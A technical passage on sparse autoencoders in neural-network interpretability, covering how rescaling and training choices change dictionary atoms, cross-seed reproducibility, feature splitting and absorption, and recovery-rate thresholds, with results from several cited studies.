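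Rotating the activations doesn't change the resulting measure, but rescaling them uniformly does. Doubling all activations halves ψ, because every example moves twice as far from the boundary. When the stretching is unequal, only the stretch perpendicular to the boundary changes ψ. In the Gaussian example, doubling the coordinate across the boundary lowers ψ from 1.60 to 0.80, while doubling a coordinate along it has no effect. Zhang and colleagues confirmed their general formula for such changes on 74 artificial maps, with a median error of 0.38%.

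Standardising each coordinate before fitting the classifier removes the effect of rescaling single axes. It also removes the invariance to rotation, because standardising after a rotation stretches the data along different directions.

The choice between raw, standardised and whitened activations makes a large difference in practice. Zhang and colleagues scored 160 combinations of image task and pretrained network. The ranking from standardised activations had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the ranking from raw activations and 0.23 with the ranking from whitened activations. With standardised activations, adding the measure to existing diagnostics slightly raised the explained variance in the number of labels needed, from 73.4% to 74.9%.

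Stretching the activations cannot make a task harder for every learner. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a learner given the map can undo the stretching first and then needs no more labels than before. The measure is informative about learners that use distances in the given coordinates, such as one that classifies an example by the labels of its neighbours.

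## How much does the choice of dictionary change the scores?

Retraining an SAE or giving it more atoms can change the scores even when the coordinates stay the same. Some of this variation is harmless, because two dictionaries can contain the same atoms in a different order. The rest depends on the SAE's training objective, the data and the number of atoms.

### The objective and its symmetries

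For an activation vector x, an SAE computes a code z and a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the atoms. In the basic version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, which keeps the code sparse.

Suppose we rotate and shift the activations, so that x becomes Qx + t. We can rotate the atoms too, replace b_dec by Qb_dec + t, and adjust the encoder to give the same codes as before. The error is then also the same, because rotation preserves length. The best dictionary for the new activations is therefore the old one, rotated. (Adam may still find a different one, since its steps depend on the axes.)

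Applying any other invertible matrix A to both the activations and the atoms changes the error to ‖A(x − x̂)‖². If A triples one coordinate, errors in that coordinate count nine times as much, so a different dictionary may be better. Uniform rescaling is a partial exception. If the atoms keep a fixed length, multiplying all activations by c gives the same problem only if λ is also multiplied by c.

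Rescaling can change whether the code uses any atom for a feature. For a feature of strength x along an atom of length 1, with nothing else active, the best code z minimises (x − z)² + λz. The solution is x − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 0.04 gets a code of zero. Multiplying its coordinate by ten raises its strength to 0.4 and its code to 0.35.

Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, train SAEs on networks that solve physical equations. Before training, they divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation so that the penalty treats all neurons alike. After training, they multiply each atom's coordinates by the same standard deviations to return the atoms to the original coordinates. Training on the raw activations could still have produced different atoms.

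The codes live in a space of their own, with one axis per atom. Replacing z by Rz and W_dec by W_dec R⁻¹ preserves the reconstruction for any invertible matrix R. But if R must also preserve the L1 norm of every code, positive or negative, it can only reorder the entries and change their signs:

- Let u and v be two columns of R. Each is the image of a code with a single 1, so each has L1 norm 1.
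- The vectors u + v and u − v are images of codes with L1 norm 2, so the sum of |uᵢ + vᵢ| + |uᵢ − vᵢ| over all coordinates is 4.
- For any numbers a and b, |a + b| + |a − b| is twice the larger of |a| and |b|. So the larger of |uᵢ| and |vᵢ|, summed over the coordinates, is 2.
- The sum of |uᵢ| + |vᵢ| is also 2, so u and v cannot both be nonzero in the same coordinate.
- R has as many columns as coordinates, so each column has exactly one nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1.

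### Why atoms have length 1

Multiplying an atom by s and dividing its code by s divides that atom's L1 penalty by s, without changing the reconstruction or making the code sparser. For example, if λ is 0.1, the atom (1, 0) with a code of 2 has a penalty of 0.2. The atom (100, 0) with a code of 0.02 gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 0.002. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that training could reduce the penalty without limit in this way.

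The usual solution is to fix every atom's length at 1. Patil and colleagues rescale the atoms to this length after every training step. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also remove the part of each gradient that points along the atom, since that part would only change the atom's length.

Fixing the atoms' lengths at 1 also rules out some mixing that the penalty allows when codes cannot be negative. For example, a matrix that turns the code (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.2) and (0, 1) into (0.2, 0.8) preserves the sum of every non-negative code. But each old atom would then be a weighted average of two new ones, and an average of two different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1. The only remaining freedom is to renumber the atoms.

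TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty to reduce, because they keep a fixed number of the largest codes. Scale still affects which codes they keep, since doubling one atom's codes can push another atom's code out of the top k.

### Equally good dictionaries

If training runs differed only in how their atoms were numbered, researchers could simply match the atoms up. But the objective has many local minima, and in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute the differences they found between runs to them. Some of these minima can be exactly equally good.

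Suppose a network represents compass directions as points spread evenly around a circle. Three atoms 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on the circle with non-negative codes. Rotating all three together changes neither the average error nor the average penalty, so the random starting weights determine their orientation. One run may place its atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each atom then has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart, although both sets span the same plane.

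Another ambiguity arises when features always occur together. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if two features with directions w₁ and w₂ always have equal strength, together they always add a multiple of w₁ + w₂ to the activations, so any other two directions with the same sum would fit just as well.

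### How many atoms reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 atoms, on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both, but different random initial weights. They then paired the atoms one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the decoder weights and once for the encoder weights. They counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

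Only 42% of the atoms were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the atoms in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active atoms reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

An atom can have a good coherence score and still not reappear in another SAE. One unshared atom responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, well above the average of 0.72. The atom it was paired with in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. On average, though, atoms found in more runs had better descriptions.

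Stretching some directions more than others changes cosines, so it can change which atoms match. This matters little for vectors in the residual stream, where such stretching is not a built-in symmetry. Elsewhere, it is safer to compare which inputs activate the atoms. For two SAEs on GPT-2, Leask and colleagues found that cosine similarity and similarity in activations agreed closely where the cosine was above 0.5.

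### Unstable atoms in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, with 16,384 atoms each. For each atom in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The average was about 75%. They called an atom stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. (The stability score of Hu and colleagues is unrelated. It concerns whether a given dictionary allows only one code.)

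| Type of SAE | Active atoms | Variance explained | Unstable atoms | Stable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active atoms. Among these four SAEs, those that explained more variance had fewer stable atoms. TopK's share of unstable atoms levelled off at about 8% after ten billion training tokens.

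These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the percentages are not directly comparable because Paulo and Belrose used other models, a different reading point and larger dictionaries, and also required the encoder weights to match. Both studies found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

Unstable atoms were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable atoms. Removing four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones, to compensate for their rarity, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The descriptions of unstable atoms also mentioned superficial features of the text more often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable atoms.

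Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable atoms accounted for the unstable atoms of SAEs from other runs almost as well as for its own. The unstable atoms of different runs therefore lay largely in the same subspace, which suggests that the runs divided up the same region differently, as in the compass example.

The researchers confirmed that this mechanism can work on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the shared subspace was large, since the unstable atoms had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, or 59–65% of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Runs that share a subspace that large agree much less than runs that share a plane. The researchers do not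 claim that this mechanism explains every unstable atom.

Whether atoms reappeared also distinguished trained from untrained networks. The share of stable atoms was far lower in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, although descriptions of the atoms could still score well. Language models had also given partly random SAEs overly high ratings.

### Splitting and composition in larger dictionaries

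Increasing the number of atoms also changes what they represent. In feature splitting, several narrower atoms in a larger dictionary replace a broad atom in a smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite an atom for base64, a way of writing data as characters, that split into separate atoms for letters, digits and encoded text.

They developed SAE stitching to distinguish such refinements from new information. It adds an atom from a larger SAE, with its code, to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. The error falls if the atom supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and rises if the smaller SAE already represented that information, because it is then counted twice. In GPT-2, atoms with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every atom in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error.

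Of the 1,536 atoms in one SAE, 657 were new compared with an SAE with 768 atoms. One of the new atoms responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary therefore lacked some features, rather than only representing them more coarsely.

Some atoms in larger dictionaries were each similar to several atoms in a smaller one, which suggests that they combine features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six atoms, one for each colour and one for each shape, can represent all nine combinations with two active atoms each. A dictionary with nine atoms can give each combination its own atom, so only one needs to be active at a time.

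To calculate the effect on the scores, we assume that the six feature directions are at right angles to each other, every feature has strength 1 when present, and there are two images of each combination. The similarity of two images is the share of their two attributes that match, and an atom's coherence is the average similarity of the pairs of images that activate it.

| Measure | Six atoms | Nine atoms |
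|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active atoms per image | 2 | 1 |
| L1 norm of the code | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average coherence | 0.6 | 1 |
| Atom overlap | 0 | 0.5 |

The "blue" atom is active on six images, which form 15 pairs. Three pairs match in both attributes and twelve match only in colour, so its coherence is (3 + 12 · 0.5)/15 = 0.6. The "blue square" atom is active on two images of the same kind, so its coherence is 1. Both dictionaries describe the same activations, but the nine-atom dictionary is better by coherence and by the number of active atoms, and worse by atom overlap.

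Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real dictionary by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of a GPT-2 SAE. It decomposed each of the 49,152 atoms into about four meta-atoms, drawn from a set of 2,304. The meta-atoms for the Albert Einstein atom included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. A language model given descriptions of an atom's meta-atoms picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time.

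In the meta-SAE, combinations of meta-atoms explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms. The meta-SAE's results also depend on its own size and sparsity, as with any SAE. Leask and colleagues therefore do not present the meta-atoms as the true units, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

### Absorption

Combining features can also leave gaps in a broad atom. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes this for hierarchical features, where one feature is present whenever another is. For example, the word "short" always comes with the feature "starts with S". Ideally, an SAE would activate one atom for each. But if the "short" atom also contains the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can leave the "starts with S" atom inactive on this word. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active atom. Chanin and colleagues call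 this feature absorption and prove that it lowers the SAE's loss in a simple hierarchical setting.

They also produced it in an artificial example with four perpendicular features and four atoms. When the features occurred independently, the SAE found all four exactly. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the atom for feature 1 became a mixture of both features, and the atom for feature 0 was inactive whenever feature 1 was present. The other two atoms were still correct.

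In an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, one atom detected most words starting with S but not "short", which another atom responded to. The second atom's cosine with a probe for the first letter was only about a fifth of the main atom's, but it was about five times as active on this word, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. It was also the most important atom for the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from it, deleting the atom no longer had a significant effect.

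Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure requires the absorbing atom to have a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe, which is barely above the typical value for random directions in Gemma. Most of the evidence therefore comes from their second requirement, that deleting the atom has a much larger effect than deleting any other atom. The measure also misses cases in which several atoms share the absorbed feature.

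Most coherence scores cannot detect absorption because they are computed from the inputs that activate an atom. If an atom for words starting with S fails to activate on some of those words, the inputs that do activate it still all start with S. Finding the missed words requires a list of words that should activate the atom.

### Attempts to make dictionaries consistent

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The SAEs' atoms have length 1, so the decoder's part of the penalty is constant and only the encoder's part has an effect. With the penalty, the share of atoms found across three random seeds, among those that remained in use, rose from under 2% to about 35%.

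However, with 40 active atoms per input, the number of atoms in use dropped by about 90%, from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared atoms rose from fewer than about 330 to around 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from this reduction in effective size, but they did not compare their SAEs with smaller ones trained without the penalty. The starting overlap was also unusually low, since Paulo and Belrose found 42% overlap between two SAEs on a related model.

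Another source of inconsistency is the SAE's encoder, which computes a code in a single step and may not find the best code for the current atoms. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) try to remove this source in *Beyond SAEs*. In an artificial test with about 3,000 atoms, they kept a trained dictionary fixed and optimised the code for each input separately, which raised the correlation with the true codes from 0.83 to 0.98. When the dictionary itself was poor, optimising the codes hardly helped.

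Their method, ConSDL, therefore optimises the codes for each input throughout training, in three steps:

- Find the non-negative code that minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty.
- Recalculate the nonzero entries without the penalty, because the penalty makes them too small.
- Update the atoms, with an extra penalty on atoms that are very similar and active on the same input.

Across 36 settings on four small vision and language models, matched atoms from different runs had an average cosine of 0.84, and their codes had an average correlation of 0.78. The cosine is 17.6% above the average for six other methods but only 1.9% above the highest among them. The correlation is 35.9% above the average and 13.3% above the highest, so the clear improvement is in the codes.

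Consistency scores can be misleading. Without the penalty on similar atoms, ConSDL's atoms on CLIP had a higher average cosine across runs, 0.85 compared with 0.78. But that dictionary contained 5,564 near-duplicates among its 12,288 atoms, while the dictionary with the penalty had only one.

Neither method would resolve the compass example, because rotating the three atoms and the encoder weights together leaves the size of the weights and the average quality of the best codes unchanged. Even if a dictionary is consistent across seeds, its atoms can still depend on its size. When Choi and colleagues enlarged a ConSDL dictionary for CLIP, one atom for golden retrievers turned into six, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles.

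### Recovery rates and thresholds

With artificial data, researchers can check directly whether a dictionary contains the true features. The score of a true feature is its largest absolute cosine similarity with any atom, and the feature recovery rate is the share of true features whose score reaches a threshold. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, prove that reordering the atoms, changing their signs or rescaling them does not change these scores. Therefore, no symmetry of the codes changes the recovery rate.

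A high threshold prevents an atom from matching more than one true feature. The two closest true features in their data are 66 degrees apart, so an atom less than 33 degrees from one feature must be more than 33 degrees from every other. An atom can therefore match only one feature if the threshold is above 0.84, the cosine of 33 degrees. A standard formula sets the threshold at the cosine of a third of the angle between the two closest features, which gives 0.93 here.

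Tajfar and Tajfar trained SAEs with 1,024 atoms on artificial data with 384 known features in 100 dimensions, using three random seeds. The table shows the results after 10,000 training steps.

| Seed | Recovered at threshold 0.80 | Recovered at threshold 0.93 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 25.0% | 0.902 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 33.1% | 0.907 |
| 2 | 97.4% | 21.9% | 0.901 |

The same dictionary recovered nearly all the features or only a quarter of them, depending on the threshold. At the standard threshold, 55% of the features were recovered with at least one seed but not all three. The average score, which does not depend on a threshold, differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds.

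The average score equals the area under the curve of recovery rate against threshold. A feature with a score of 0.9 counts as recovered at every threshold up to 0.9, so it contributes 0.9 to the area. A small change in a feature's score changes the average only slightly, but it can change whether the feature counts as recovered at a given threshold.

Individual features' scores can change even when the average does not. If one feature's score rises from 0.85 to 0.95 and another's falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the average stays the same, but both scores cross a threshold of 0.93. The average also needs a baseline, because 1,024 random atoms in 100 dimensions would already give an average of about a third.

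Tajfar and Tajfar also derived conditions under which a feature recovered by one dictionary must be recovered by another. The conditions were never wrong, but the dictionaries from different seeds differed too much for them to guarantee that even one feature would be recovered across seeds. These experiments used synthetic dictionaries and small SAEs trained on synthetic data. In a language model the true features are unknown, so nobody can calculate a recovery rate. Matching atoms between runs also requires a threshold. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied theirs, the shares of stable and unstable atoms changed, but the SAE types stayed in the same order.

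### Seeds, subspaces and averages

Training several SAEs with different seeds and averaging their scores works well for a property of whole dictionaries, such as average coherence. The spread between seeds shows how large a difference must be to exceed seed variation. A single atom may have no counterpart in the other runs, so reporting how often it reappears is more useful than averaging its score.

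Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary by pooling the atoms of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the atoms that reappeared most often across the SAEs and briefly training the result. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But the training made some atoms less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

Agreement between seeds does not rule out an error common to every run. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the random seed, so the same gap in the "starts with S" feature may appear each time. Choi and colleagues found that consistency across seeds correlated strongly (0.90) with recovery of the true atoms on artificial data. Those data had no hierarchy of features, so the result does not show that consistent dictionaries avoid absorption.

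Reporting a subspace instead of separate atoms suits cases like the compass, where every run finds the same plane. The plane's dimension and the features it contains do not depend on how a run divides it into atoms. But a subspace has no coherence score of its own. The length of an activation's projection onto the plane could serve as a score, but it would show only that a compass direction is present, not which one. This length also depends on an inner product, and someone still has to decide which atoms to group into a subspace.

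Replacing a threshold with an average, or with the full distribution of cosines, removes an arbitrary choice and makes comparisons between dictionaries more stable. To support a claim about a particular feature, a researcher can report that feature's score in each run. None of these remedies accounts for the number of atoms. A researcher comparing the coherence of two networks can use the same type of SAE, number of atoms and number of active atoms for both, then repeat the comparison with a larger dictionary to see whether the same network still scores higher.
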